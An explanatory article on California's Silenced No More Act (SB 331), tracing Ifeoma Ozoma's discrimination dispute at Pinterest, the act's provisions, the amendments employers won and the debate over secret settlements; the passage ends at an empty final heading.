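# Ifeoma Ozoma, Earthseed and California's Silenced No More Act

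## Ozoma's case at Pinterest and the gap in California law

California's Silenced No More Act limits agreements that stop workers from talking about harassment, discrimination and other unlawful conduct at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 7, 2021. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021), amends the two code sections that contain two narrower laws from 2018. Ifeoma Ozoma, a technology policy specialist who had worked at Google, Facebook and the image-sharing company Pinterest, helped campaign for the act, and her consulting firm Earthseed was one of its official sponsors. In June 2020 she had alleged race and sex discrimination at Pinterest, breaking an agreement with the company, and the 2018 laws only partly protected her.

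### The agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract term that requires a person to keep specified information secret. Companies first used NDAs mainly to protect trade secrets. By February 2021, Silicon Valley was well known for asking people to sign them when they took a job and again when they left (KQED, *New California Bill Takes Aim at Non-Disclosure Agreements*). *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 331 for an April 2021 hearing, gives a typical clause, under which the terms of the contract are "absolutely confidential between the parties" and any disclosure beyond what is needed to carry them out is a material breach.

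Read literally, that clause keeps only the contract secret, but lawyers often add wording that extends the secrecy to the underlying dispute and sets a financial penalty for talking. The committee's example was the gymnast McKayla Maroney, one of more than 200 people whom the team doctor Larry Nassar sexually abused. Her settlement reportedly set a $100,000 penalty if she spoke publicly about it. She spoke anyway, and USA Gymnastics later indicated that it would not try to collect.

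A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise someone, usually an employer, even truthfully. The committee's sample, from a major corporation's employment contract, forbids any statement, "truthful or otherwise", that may harm the company's business, image, reputation or goodwill, including statements about past and future products. Truth is no defence to a claim for breach of this clause, as it would be to a defamation claim. Some contracts reportedly set damages of up to a million dollars for a single violation. The committee doubted that courts would enforce the most extreme sums, and federal labour law already protected some discussion of harassment and discrimination complaints. But a worker who cannot afford to challenge a clause in court may obey it even if it is invalid.

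These promises are usually part of a larger contract. A settlement agreement ends a legal dispute, usually in return for payment. A separation agreement, or severance agreement, is made when a worker leaves a job, and it often gives severance pay in return for promises. One common promise is a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over past events. Someone who has signed only a release can still talk about what happened.

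### Ozoma at Pinterest

Ozoma joined Pinterest in July 2018 as the second member of its public policy and social impact team. TIME's *Pinterest and the Subtle Poison of Sexism and Racism in Silicon Valley*, from March 2021, gives the fullest account of her time there. She worked on blocking searches for anti-vaccination posts, built relationships with the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and pushed the company to stop promoting former slave plantations as wedding venues. Her first performance review, after six months, was glowing.

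By then she was already disputing her pay. Pinterest sorted jobs into numbered levels, which set salaries and stock grants. About two months after she started, Ozoma saw the chart of levels and concluded that her job description belonged at Level 6, while Pinterest had her at Level 4. (The Root's August 2020 article *'There Is Literally No Way to Catch Up'* puts the gap at three levels.) TIME reported a shortfall of about $64,000 a year in salary and 33,675 shares, which Ozoma thought could have come to nearly $2.5 million over four years. The company told her that she lacked the experience for a higher level, although its documentation did not specify a required number of years. A Pinterest spokesperson later told TIME that the company had investigated thoroughly and found her pay and level appropriate.

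Ozoma said in KQED's *Silicon Valley's Black Employees Question Corporate Claims That Black Lives Matter* that she spent five months going between her manager, his manager and human resources before hiring a lawyer, Peter Rukin. Aerica Shimizu Banks, who is Black and Japanese American and joined in 2019 to run Pinterest's Washington office, believed the company had placed her a level too low and also hired Rukin.

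In June 2019, during the dispute, a white male colleague leaked Ozoma's personal details. Her name, photograph and phone number spread to forums including 4chan and 8chan, and she received threats of rape and death. The Root reported that Pinterest did not punish the employee, but Ozoma told KQED that it fired him a week later. Her account is more credible on this point because it favours a company she was otherwise accusing. The Root also reported that the chief executive, Ben Silbermann, apologised to her and offered to send a security officer, which she declined. She complained that Pinterest did not help her get the material taken down.

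Ozoma also objected to a later performance review. She said that her manager faulted her for not listing the "pros" of promoting slave plantations, and that the review then affected her pay. Bloomberg's *Pinterest Policy Officials Leave, Alleging Discrimination* (2020), which drew on her tweets and a document she supplied, described the criticism more mildly, as a complaint that she had not provided more options or considered alternatives.

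Ten months after taking on the case, Rukin filed complaints for both women with the California Department of Fair Employment and Housing. The department enforced the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), the state's main law against discrimination at work and in housing. The parties settled both complaints in mediation, and the women negotiated their departures in May 2020. Ozoma received six months of severance pay and lost her unvested stock. According to TIME, both severance packages included NDAs.

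On June 2, 2020, amid the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Pinterest published a statement of support for Black Lives Matter, which Ozoma saw as hypocrisy. She and Banks drafted their accounts, alerted reporters, and posted the accounts on Twitter on June 15. Pinterest did not sue, but Ozoma had taken legal advice before posting and knew the risk. "If Pinterest decided to sue me, I would be bankrupted," she told an NPR reporter the following March, in Michigan Public's *'It Really Is A Gag Order'* (2021).

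Reporting from the time shows that Ozoma spoke out a few weeks after leaving Pinterest, although the Senate committee wrote that she did so about a year after leaving. Bloomberg reported that both women left in late May 2020, and The Hill's *2 black women allege racial discrimination at Pinterest after leaving company* (2020), published that June, reported that they had left "last month". Shareholders who sued Pinterest in December also dated the departures to May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pinterest Shareholder Suit Alleges Discrimination* (2020). The committee's footnote cites the NPR story, which reported that Ozoma "kept quiet for more than a year". This probably refers to the time she spent disputing her pay. In a June tweet reproduced in The Express Tribune's *Two former Pinterest policy employees say they faced racism at work*, Ozoma wrote that she had "fought for over a full year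 to be paid and leveled fairly". Bort (2020), in *2 Black women publicly resigned from Pinterest*, likewise wrote that she had stayed silent while she tried to work within the corporate system.

Pinterest first responded that it had investigated thoroughly and was "confident both employees were treated fairly". In a Business Insider report quoted by The Root, a person familiar with management's thinking called the affair a case of "mismanaged expectations" and said that both women were well paid and had received several raises. Banks replied that she had received neither a raise nor a promotion. By August the company's tone had changed. A spokesperson said that Pinterest never wanted anyone to feel as the two women had, and Silbermann told staff he was embarrassed that he had not understood the depth of the hardship many of them had experienced. Neither statement admitted discrimination.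 The women settled their complaints without suing, so no court ruled on their allegations.

The shareholders' case eventually loosened the NDAs. Progressive Charlestown's *RI Treasurer Magaziner, Pinterest, Inc. Shareholders Secure Major Governance Reforms* (2021) describes the November 2021 settlement, in which Pinterest agreed to release former employees who wanted to discuss the facts of their mistreatment. Ozoma and Banks had taken the risk well over a year earlier.

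### What the 2018 laws covered

California had already restricted this kind of secrecy. After the #MeToo movement exposed serial sexual harassers, the Senate Judiciary Committee held two hearings in early 2018 on how they had escaped consequences, and the Legislature passed two bills that year.

The first was SB 820, the STAND (Stand Together Against Non-Disclosure) Act. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 820* (2018) voided any term in a settlement agreement made on or after January 1, 2019 that prevented disclosure of "factual information" related to certain claims. These were claims of sexual assault, sexual harassment in business and professional relationships, harassment or discrimination "based on sex" at work or by a landlord, and retaliation for reporting such harassment or discrimination. The parties could still keep the amount paid secret, and a claimant could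 ask for a term shielding her identity unless a public body or official was a party. The law applied only once someone had filed a claim in court or with an administrative agency, so a company that settled before any filing could still require confidentiality.

The second bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1300* (2018), barred employers from making workers sign away FEHA claims, or the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, as a condition of getting or keeping a job or in exchange for a raise or bonus. It was broader than the STAND Act in that it protected information about unlawful acts "including, but not limited to, sexual harassment", so it also covered race discrimination. But the committee concluded that the wording left out separation agreements, because they are a condition of the job ending. SB 1300 also exempted negotiated settlements of claims that the employee had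 already filed, including through the employer's internal complaint process.

Put together, the two laws left a worker in this position:

| Type of agreement | Silence about sex discrimination | Silence about race discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Required for a job, raise or bonus | Barred by SB 1300 | Barred by SB 1300 |
| Settlement of a claim filed in court or with an agency | Void under the STAND Act | Permitted |
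| Settlement or separation agreement with no such claim filed | Permitted | Permitted |

In the middle row, a Black woman could be free to tell only part of her story. Suppose she files a state complaint alleging that her employer underpaid her because of her sex and her race, and then settles it with an NDA. Under the STAND Act she could say publicly that the company had discriminated against her as a woman, but if she said it had also discriminated against her as a Black person, the company could sue her for breach of contract. Yet the evidence for both claims might be the same salary, manager and remark. She could argue that she was allowed to disclose a fact bearing on both claims because it was "factual information" about the sex claim, but she would be making that argument as a defendant. Banks described the difficulty to TIME as a question she could not answer about her own treatment: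 "is this a racist or sexist thing that happened to me?"

The committee went further and wrote that the STAND Act "did not apply" because Ozoma's allegations also rested on race. The Act's text supports a narrower reading, closer to TIME's, that it protected what she said about sex but not what she said about race. Even that protection depended on when the complaints were filed. According to TIME, Rukin filed them before the women left. The Root reports that the women resigned first and filed later. If they had also signed their NDAs before filing, the STAND Act would not have covered even the sex claims. In either case, neither law protected what Ozoma said about race.

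Another Pinterest case shows how much the legal category of a claim mattered. Françoise Brougher, the company's former chief operating officer, who is white, sued for sex discrimination in August 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that Ozoma's and Banks's statements had encouraged her to come forward. In December she settled for $22.5 million without an NDA. Because she had filed a sex discrimination claim in court, the STAND Act would have voided any term hiding the facts behind it. She also had far more bargaining power than Ozoma and Banks, who were policy managers, so the law may not be why her settlement had no NDA.

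Ozoma also saw a problem that covering more types of claims would not fix. She told KQED in early 2021 that even agreements written to comply with the 2018 laws used language designed to confuse and intimidate. She thought people without a lawyer might believe they were bound when they were not.

### Earthseed

Ozoma founded Earthseed in 2020, the year she left Pinterest. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *TEC Talks* (2021) describes it as a consulting firm that advises individuals, organisations and companies on technology accountability, public policy, health misinformation and related communications. *Breaking the Code of Silence* (Ozoma and De Angelis, 2026) traces the name to a movement in Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower* whose central belief is that God is change. Ozoma took from Butler the idea that she could not change everything but could change what was within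 her reach, and she knew how laws are made from her background in public policy.

*How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths* (Hendrix, 2021) links Ozoma to the Tech Worker Handbook, a collection of resources for technology workers deciding whether to speak out on matters of public interest. The handbook was informed by practices she had gathered. She has since become director of technology policy at Kapor Center Advocacy, and the Kapor Center's *Ifeoma Ozoma* profile describes her work at Earthseed as a past role.

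In 2020, Ozoma was in a position to help close the gap in California law that her own agreement had exposed. Through Rukin, she and Banks approached Connie Leyva, the state senator who had carried the STAND Act, and worked with her to draft the bill that became SB 331.

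## The supporters' case and what the act prohibits

Supporters of SB 331 argued mainly on behalf of people who never sign these agreements. When an employer pays one worker to keep quiet, her colleagues do not hear about her complaint, and the next person the same manager mistreats may think she is the only one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had seen this happen with sexual harassment and found "no obvious rationale" for a rule limited to such cases. Silence can also hide a pattern of racial abuse or of hostility to disabled workers.

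This argument holds even if the worker who signs is happy with the bargain. She may want the money, and both she and her employer may want a quick end to the dispute, but the secrecy also harms future colleagues, who have no say in the contract. Equal Rights Advocates, in *ERA Co-Sponsors “Silenced No More” Act to end silencing of workers* (2021), pointed to Ozoma and Banks, whose accounts drew wide press interest and led other women to describe their own experiences. Their case shows that one account can bring out others, though a single case cannot show how often secrecy prevents this.

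Supporters also thought that the 2018 laws wrongly separated sex discrimination from other kinds that workers faced along with it. Mariko Yoshihara, policy director of the California Employment Lawyers Association, told dot.LA, a technology news site, that Ozoma faced discrimination as a Black woman, so an agreement that let her discuss only her sex made no sense. Force the Issue, a group that collects workers' stories, wrote to the committee that those stories often involve more than one form of discrimination. Disability groups had their own reasons to support the bill. Disability Rights California's June 2021 letter, *SB 331 (Leyva) as amended April 15, 2021* (2021), cited 26,379 claims of disability bias at work in 2012. Such claims are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how many ended in secret settlements.

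The sponsors also argued from principle, writing in a letter the committee quoted that nobody should have to sign away the freedom to talk about harassment or discrimination when starting or leaving a job. SB 1300 already stopped employers from demanding silence in return for a job. It is hard to see why they should be able to demand it in return for severance pay, when the worker is about to lose her income. Ozoma told dot.LA that signing was "my only option for retaining health insurance and compensation" at the start of the pandemic.

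### The campaign

State Senator Connie Leyva, a Democrat from Chino, carried the bill and introduced it on February 8, 2021. That day, Equal Rights Advocates named only itself and the California Employment Lawyers Association as sponsors, the outside groups that propose or officially back a bill. Its announcement quoted Ozoma as a former Pinterest employee and did not mention Earthseed. By the April 13 hearing, the committee listed Earthseed as the third sponsor. Leyva's statement on the bill's final passage, which IE Community News published as *Senator Leyva’s “Silenced No More Act” Clears Final Legislative Hurdle*, named all three.

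Ozoma was involved well before Earthseed appeared on the list. She told dot.LA that people had discussed widening the STAND Act in 2020, but that the Legislature put off anything unrelated to COVID. Her lawyer, who knew she had worked with state legislatures for Pinterest, discussed an expansion with her and introduced her to the two other sponsors, and together they went to Leyva's office. She was one of several people behind the idea, and she contributed her experience of how legislatures work and an easy-to-follow case that Leyva and the committee both used to explain the bill. She also argued for it in interviews and in a New York Times opinion piece.

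Another 35 organisations had supported the bill by April, according to the committee. Many were unions, legal aid groups and civil rights organisations. Several worked on technology, including TechEquity Collaborative, the Real Facebook Oversight Board and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. Engine, a policy group for startups, later praised the bill in *California Bill on NDAs a Model for the Entire Tech Ecosystem* and compared it with the state's ban on non-compete agreements, which had made it easier for workers to change jobs and start companies.

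Pinterest also supported the bill, as Dave (2021) reported when Newsom signed it. Ozoma suspected the company wanted publicity, because it announced its support on the day her opinion piece came out. She also told dot.LA that no other company had broken with the California Chamber of Commerce to back the bill. The committee's April list already included a few small firms, such as Radical Candor and Vaya Consulting, but Pinterest was by far the best known.

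The Assembly passed the bill 58 to 13 on August 26, and the Senate gave it final approval 30 to 8 on August 30 (WilmerHale, *New CA Law on Nondisclosure Provisions*, 2021).

### Settlements of filed claims

The act, SB 331, amends two sections of California law. Section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which the STAND Act created, applies to settlements of claims already filed in court or with an administrative agency. Such a settlement cannot prevent or restrict disclosure of "factual information" related to the claim. The act removed the words "based on sex" from the parts on work and housing, so the ban now extends to harassment and discrimination on any ground that FEHA protects, including race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It also covers an employer's failure to prevent such treatment, and retaliation against a worker who reports or opposes it.

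The word "restrict" closed a possible loophole in the STAND Act, which banned only terms that "prevent" disclosure. The committee imagined a clause that allowed a worker to talk only on top of Mount Everest, at midnight, beside an albino gibbon. A lawyer could argue that such a clause did not prevent disclosure.

A term that breaks these rules is void, and a judge cannot approve an order with the same effect. The act keeps the STAND Act's exceptions for the payment amount and the claimant's identity.

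The wider ban applies to agreements made on or after January 1, 2022, while the ban for sex-based claims still dates from 2019. Newsom signed the act almost three months before the wider ban began. The day after he signed it, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips suggested in *Employers Take Note* (2021) that employers review their active cases and decide whether to settle any with an NDA before the year ended.

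### Job conditions and separation agreements

Section 12964.5 of the Government Code, added by SB 1300, limits what an employer can demand in return for a job, a raise or a bonus. SB 331 extended it to "any agreement related to an employee's separation from employment". An employer cannot use any of these agreements to stop a worker from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace.

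Those acts include not only harassment and discrimination but any conduct that the worker has "reasonable cause to believe" is unlawful. She could disclose unpaid overtime or, in the committee's example, a restaurant's use of spoiled meat in its hamburgers. She does not have to prove that a law was broken. This matters most for harassment, because courts treat it as unlawful only if it is severe or pervasive enough, which a worker cannot judge with certainty beforehand. Leyva took the "reasonable cause" wording from the state's whistleblower law after employers complained that her draft was too loose. The change also narrowed existing law slightly, since SB 1300 had covered "potentially unlawful" conduct as well, as Yeyni (2021) pointed out in *California Employer Compliance*.

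An employer can still include a broad non-disparagement clause, or another clause restricting what a worker can disclose about workplace conditions, if the agreement also contains a notice. The notice must say, in roughly the statute's words, that nothing in the agreement stops the worker from "discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace". It must give harassment and discrimination as examples and add "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". This partly addresses Ozoma's complaint that agreements written to comply with the 2018 laws still confused and intimidated people. A worker can understand the notice without a lawyer, although it may be several pages away from a clause that appears to forbid such disclosures.

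An employer offering a separation agreement must also tell the worker that she has a right to consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. She can sign sooner if her choice is knowing and voluntary. The employer cannot hurry her by lying, by threatening to withdraw or change the offer, or by giving better terms to people who sign early. Akin Gump's *California Expands Prohibition on Certain Nondisclosure and Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2022) treats this duty as applying only when the agreement restricts what the worker can disclose about workplace conditions, while Yeyni treats it as applying to separation agreements generally. The safer course for an employer is to give the five days with every separation agreement.

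The act still allows a separation agreement to include a general release of claims, keep the amount of severance pay secret, and protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. The most important exception is for a "negotiated" settlement of a FEHA claim that the worker has filed in court, with an agency, in arbitration or another private forum, or through the employer's internal complaint process. To count as negotiated, the agreement must be voluntary, deliberate and informed, and it must give the worker something of value. The worker must also have a lawyer, or have notice and an opportunity to hire one.

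Ozoma understated the bill's penalties when she told dot.LA that it "doesn't have a punishment". A clause that breaks section 12964.5 is unenforceable, and an employer that includes one commits an unlawful employment practice, for which a worker can seek compensatory and punitive damages. According to WilmerHale, workers could also challenge a breach of either section through the Labor Code, which forbids unlawful contract terms, and seek civil penalties.

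By mid-2026, neither section had changed in substance. The text of Code of Civil Procedure section 1001, checked that July, includes a January 2023 update that corrected the wording of a cross-reference. In April, the California Government Code still listed SB 331 as the latest amendment to section 12964.5. But section 1001 relies on FEHA to define discrimination, so a change to FEHA can change what section 1001 covers without amending it. In 2026, for example, the Legislature sent Newsom a bill to add menopause-related conditions to FEHA's definition of sex, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026).

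### One worker and four agreements

Suppose a Black engineer leaves her company after the act has taken effect, and she believes it paid her less than her white colleagues because of her race. Whether she can talk about her pay depends on what she did before she signed an agreement with the company.

**She signs a standard separation agreement.** She has never complained, and the company lays her off with the form it gives everyone. Section 12964.5 protects her. Sarchet confirms in *California Further Restricts "Non-Disparagement" Provisions in Employment Settlement and Severance Agreements* that the rule applies even without a lawsuit, claim or internal complaint. She can take the severance pay, promise not to sue, and still tell a reporter why she thinks the company underpaid her, but the company can require her to keep the severance amount secret.

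**She settles after filing with an agency.** She files a race discrimination complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department, which received Ozoma's complaint under its former name, and then negotiates a settlement. Section 12964.5 no longer helps her because it has an exception for negotiated settlements. Section 1001 has no such exception, so she can still disclose the facts related to her race claim.

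However, she should be careful about what she includes in the complaint. Akin Gump noted that the settlement could still stop her from disclosing unlawful acts outside FEHA that she did not allege. For example, if she also knew that the company withheld overtime pay but left that out of the complaint, she might have to keep quiet about it.

**She settles after only an internal complaint.** She complains to human resources, hires a lawyer and negotiates a payment to settle the complaint and leave. Section 1001 does not apply, because she has filed nothing in court or with an agency. Section 12964.5 would normally apply to her departure, but it exempts settlements of claims filed through the employer's internal complaint process. The company therefore appears free to buy her silence about race discrimination.

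Legal commentary supports this reading. Akin Gump identified internal complaints as one of the main situations where the exception matters in practice. Kruis, a mediator, reached the same conclusion in *The Shrinking Scope of Arbitration and Confidentiality Clauses*. Kruis also listed five days to find a lawyer among the exception's conditions, although the statute puts that period in its rules for separation agreements. Law firms that advise employers have an interest in reading the exception broadly, but the committee described it the same way to legislators before they voted. These are all interpretations of the text, not court rulings.

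It is less clear what counts as using the internal complaint process. A departing worker's email to a manager or a letter from her lawyer might not be enough, in which case the ordinary rule for separation agreements would protect her. Fisher Phillips advised employers to consider using non-disclosure terms in "pre-litigation claims" before a filing made them unavailable. When the worker is leaving, employers can safely follow that advice only if the exception applies.

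Oddly, an engineer who complained to human resources can lose the right to speak, while a colleague who said nothing and signed the standard form keeps it. The sponsors wrote that workers should never have to give up this right, but the act lets a worker sell it under certain conditions. A lawyer may help her get a good price, but that does nothing for the colleagues who might have learned from her account, and who were central to the supporters' case. Another 2018 law offers little help here. It applies at any stage of a dispute, as Plaintiff Magazine (2019) explained, but it protects only testimony about alleged crimes and sexual harassment that a court, agency or legislature has requested.

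**She wants to reveal conduct that is dangerous but lawful.** She signs the standard separation agreement, then wants to discuss a serious product defect that no law requires the company to fix. If she reasonably believes that selling the product is illegal, the act protects her even if she is wrong. If she knows that it is legal, the company can hold her to her promise of silence unless another law protects her.

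Her lawyer might point out that the statute's definition of protected information "includes, but is not limited to" the examples it gives. But the definition still covers only information about *unlawful* acts, and the statute separately allows employers to protect confidential information that does not involve such acts. The committee also wrote that employers could still forbid criticism of lawful matters. Its examples, a badly dressed chief executive and bad-tasting hamburgers, were harmless, but nothing in the text treats a lawful danger differently.

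### Ozoma's own agreement

The act did not free Ozoma from the agreement she signed in 2020. The wider version of section 1001 covers race claims like hers, but only in agreements made from 2022 onwards.

The bill's April 2021 text, which the committee attached to its analysis, might have helped her. It extended section 1001's ban to race discrimination but kept the STAND Act's start date of January 1, 2019, so on its face it would have voided the part of her agreement that covered race. The Legislature added the 2022 cut-off before it passed the bill.

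Section 12964.5 would not have helped Ozoma either. Nothing in it suggests that the new rule for separation agreements applies to agreements from 2020. Even if it did, the exception for negotiated settlements would probably have applied, because she had a lawyer and was settling a complaint she had filed with the state. Her release came from the shareholders' settlement with Pinterest.

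## The employers' objections and the changes they won

The Legislature added the 2022 cut-off on August 16, 2021, in the last of three rounds of amendments. Most of the earlier changes responded to a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed thirteen opponents, including the California Restaurant Association, the California Farm Bureau and the Western Electrical Contractors Association. The list leaves out CalChamber itself, so the coalition may have had slightly more than thirteen members.

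### Why employers pay severance

The coalition's main argument was that severance payments "are not automatic or required". An employer offers one in return for a promise not to sue and protection for its trade secrets and reputation. The coalition called reputation "often a critical factor". If the law stops employers from buying protection for their reputations, they may offer less money or none. The coalition predicted that SB 331 would "essentially eliminate the use of severance agreements".

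This argument is strongest for workers who have nothing they want to disclose. Suppose a company would pay a departing accountant $15,000 for her promise not to sue and another $5,000 for her silence. If it can no longer buy her silence, it may offer only $15,000. She would then lose $5,000, just as her salary stops, in exchange for a right she never planned to use. Supporters wanted to protect the colleagues who would learn from other people's accounts, but that protection could reduce the severance of departing workers like her.

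The committee agreed that employers need an incentive to offer severance and that smaller payments would hurt people at a precarious time, but it rejected the claim that severance would disappear. An employer could still pay for a release of claims, protection for its trade secrets, and a promise not to criticise its lawful business, but not for silence about unlawful acts. The committee conceded that this restriction "might somewhat reduce the value" of a severance agreement to an employer.

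It doubted that the loss would be large. A former employee rarely has enough money to pay substantial damages, and suing her draws more attention to her allegations and makes the employer look bad for attacking her.

The committee weakened that reply by also writing that even an invalid clause can powerfully deter people from speaking. An employer doesn't need to sue if the worker is too frightened to talk. Ozoma believed a lawsuit would bankrupt her, although Pinterest never brought one. So silence may be worth more to employers than the cost and embarrassment of a lawsuit would suggest.

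Supporters could have given a better answer, that if employers pay less because they can't hide unlawful conduct, the law is having its intended effect. But the accountant would still get less money. How much less depends on how much employers pay for silence, and the committee's analysis gave no figures for this. Researchers have since studied the effects of the 2018 laws, but at the time legislators were weighing competing predictions about incentives.

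### Releases, trade secrets and secret amounts

The coalition also claimed that the bill would void releases of claims. The February draft banned any term in a separation agreement that had the "purpose or effect" of denying a worker the right to disclose unlawful acts. The coalition reasoned that filing a lawsuit discloses information, so a court might decide that a promise not to sue had the forbidden effect. An employer could then pay severance and still be sued by the person it had paid. The committee replied that the bill was not meant to change the law on releases, and Leyva offered an amendment to make this explicit.

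The objection about trade secrets was weaker. The committee found nothing in the draft that would stop an employer from protecting its intellectual property, unless perhaps the "trade secret" was a plan to commit a crime. Leyva agreed to add explicit protection anyway.

Employers also wanted to keep severance amounts secret. They feared that workers would compare payments and resent the differences, which could lead to the legal disputes that severance is supposed to prevent. Leyva accepted this request too. The committee did not discuss the case for letting workers compare payments. Ozoma's dispute began when she looked at Pinterest's chart of job levels, and comparing severance payments could likewise help workers discover discrimination.

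### Lawyers, lawsuits and the incentive to wait

The committee summarised three other objections without directly answering them.

The coalition argued that the bill would benefit trial lawyers, who would take a share of any settlement, more than employees. It pointed out that an employer could still obtain a non-disparagement agreement when settling a claim if the worker had an opportunity to consult a lawyer. Lawyers did have an interest in the bill, which the California Employment Lawyers Association sponsored and Consumer Attorneys of California supported. But a worker only needs the opportunity to consult a lawyer, and she can decide whether the advice is worth its cost. Leyva's amendments moved further from the coalition's position by giving workers time to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement.

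The coalition also warned of costly lawsuits, because workers could seek civil penalties, punitive damages and attorney's fees. This was a reasonable concern for an employer that used an old form by mistake. But if workers could only ask a court to ignore an illegal clause, they would have little reason to challenge it, and employers would risk little by putting it in every agreement. The amendments left these penalties in place.

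Finally, the coalition predicted that employers would wait for a worker to file a formal claim before offering severance, because the bill allowed non-disparagement agreements after that. But waiting helps the employer only if she uses its internal complaint process or a private forum such as arbitration. If she files a discrimination claim in court or with a state agency, section 1001 bars a settlement that stops her from disclosing the facts of that claim.

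An employer can't control whether a worker complains internally or to the state agency. A delay might push her towards the agency, so the employer has a reason to settle before she files there. If she has no complaint, the employer gains nothing by waiting and goes without a release in the meantime. The incentive the coalition described is therefore real mainly for internal complaints, where the act still lets employers pay for silence.

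### What each amendment changed

CalMatters' *SB 331* (2021) reproduces every version of the bill, which makes it possible to match the amendments to the objections.

| Date | Change | Objection it met |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | "Potentially unlawful" conduct became conduct the worker has "reasonable cause to believe is unlawful" | The draft covered almost any conduct |
| April 15 | For separation agreements, a ban on terms that "prohibit" disclosure replaced the "purpose or effect" test | The test was broad and confusing |
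| April 15 | The bill expressly allowed general releases | Releases might be void |
| April 15 | The bill expressly protected trade secrets and other confidential information that did not involve unlawful acts | Employers might lose control of this information |
| April 15 | Employers could keep secret the amount paid "in settlement of a claim" | Workers might compare severance payments (only partly met) |
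| April 15 | Employers had to give departing workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer | None; this added a protection for workers |
| June 9 | Broad non-disparagement clauses and similar terms had to include a notice of the right to discuss unlawful acts | None directly |
| August 16 | Employers could keep secret the amount paid "in a severance agreement" | Workers might compare severance payments |
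| August 16 | The wider ban on secret settlements applied only to agreements made from 2022 | None that the committee had listed in April |

The change to "reasonable cause" mattered because, as the committee admitted, "pretty much any conduct is 'potentially unlawful'". Suppose a worker publicly accuses her manager of stealing from customers, and her only evidence is that he has bought an expensive car. The original wording might have protected her, because theft is possible. Under the new test, she needs a better reason, such as having seen him charge customers for work that nobody did.

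Leyva gave employers less on the "purpose or effect" test. The April amendment removed the test for separation agreements but kept it for agreements required for a job, raise or bonus, where it remains in the enacted law. An employer therefore can't defend such an agreement just by showing that it doesn't expressly forbid disclosure.

The drafters took two attempts to let employers keep severance amounts secret. In April, they used a sentence from section 1001 that protects the secrecy of the amount paid "in settlement of a claim". Many people who receive severance have never made a claim, so an employer could reasonably worry that the exception did not cover an ordinary layoff. The August amendment removed the doubt by referring to the amount paid "in a severance agreement".

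The June notice gave employers a standard sentence to copy into their forms, which lowered the risk of accidentally writing an illegal clause. But it also meant that an employer could now break the law by leaving the sentence out.

The August cut-off protected employers that had already paid for secrecy about racial, disability or other discrimination not covered by the STAND Act. Without it, the bill could have voided promises of silence in settlements dating back to 2019 while letting the workers keep the money. The same amendment described the other changes to section 1001 as "clarifying existing law". One of these changes added the word "restrict", so the Legislature apparently meant that word to apply to sex-based claims settled since 2019 as well.

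### The Chamber withdraws its opposition

CalChamber dropped its opposition after the August amendments. Its *Final Status Report on Major Business Bills* (2021) lists its position as "Neutral" and attributes this to the cumulative changes, including the final set. CalChamber described that set as narrowing the bill's language and clarifying that severance amounts could stay confidential. The 2022 cut-off is the only substantial narrowing in the set. Ashley Hoffman, a policy advocate for the Chamber, also told dot.LA that the new wording on severance amounts had settled its concerns.

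The Chamber had not won its main argument, as employers still could not use severance to buy silence about unlawful acts and workers could still sue over illegal clauses. But it had made sure that severance agreements could include a release of claims, which may be the part many employers value most, and had removed much of the uncertainty about what else employers could put in them. The Chamber may never have regarded SB 331 as one of the year's worst bills. Its final report marks several employment bills as current or former "job killers", but not SB 331.

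It is unclear whether the other opponents also withdrew. In its account of the session, CalChamber said it had worked with allied business groups to negotiate amendments to several bills, but it announced only its own change of position on SB 331.

The Senate first passed the bill on May 6 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB331* (2021). After the Chamber withdrew its opposition, the Assembly passed the bill by 58 to 13 and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 8, so the Chamber's new position made little difference to the Senate count.

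Newsom then signed SB 331. The Chamber's neutrality removed a possible reason for a veto, but he might have signed the bill anyway. That year he signed some employment bills that the Chamber opposed, including one on pay in the garment industry, and vetoed others, including one on farm workers' union elections.

### Objections from victims' lawyers

Some lawyers who represent victims of harassment and assault also oppose broad limits on secret settlements, though for different reasons from employers. Gloria Allred, who has represented many women accusing powerful men of sexual misconduct, defended confidential settlements in a 2019 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, arguing that victims have a right to keep what happened to them private. Debra Katz, who represented Christine Blasey Ford during Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation, and her law partner Lisa Banks argued against banning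 NDAs in the Washington Post that year. They wrote that a ban would put the burden on victims, because employers would have less reason to settle before a public lawsuit.

Both pieces concern limits on secret settlements in general. They appeared more than a year before Leyva introduced SB 331, so neither assesses that bill.

Reformers can answer the privacy concern by saying that a right to speak doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Leyva described her bill as helping survivors speak out "if they so wish". A claimant can also use the act's exception to keep her identity confidential, which protects her if the employer might otherwise name her. But she can't use the exception if she settles with a city government or another public body.

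The bargaining problem is harder to solve. If an employer would pay an extra $50,000 for a victim's silence, a law that makes her promise unenforceable may cost her that money. She may need it for rent or therapy and have no wish to discuss the case. This objection is stronger coming from victims' lawyers than from employers, because the lawyers' job is to get victims the best result they can.

Reformers reply that a worker's silence may leave future colleagues exposed to the same manager. They also doubt that workers always choose silence freely. If the law lets a worker sell her silence, an employer can make the whole payment depend on it, and someone who has just lost her income may feel unable to refuse. Allowing secrecy only when the victim asks for it would not fully solve this, because the employer could make its offer depend on her asking.

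Under SB 331, a worker who has filed a discrimination claim with the state can't sell her silence about its facts, but one who has complained only to human resources apparently can. Her lawyer can use the threat of a state filing to raise the price, since the employer couldn't buy her silence after she filed. Katz's argument about early settlements therefore applies less to SB 331 than it would to a complete ban. However, a worker needs to know about this option before she files, and without a lawyer she may not learn of it in time.

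## What the evidence shows about settlements, speech and employers

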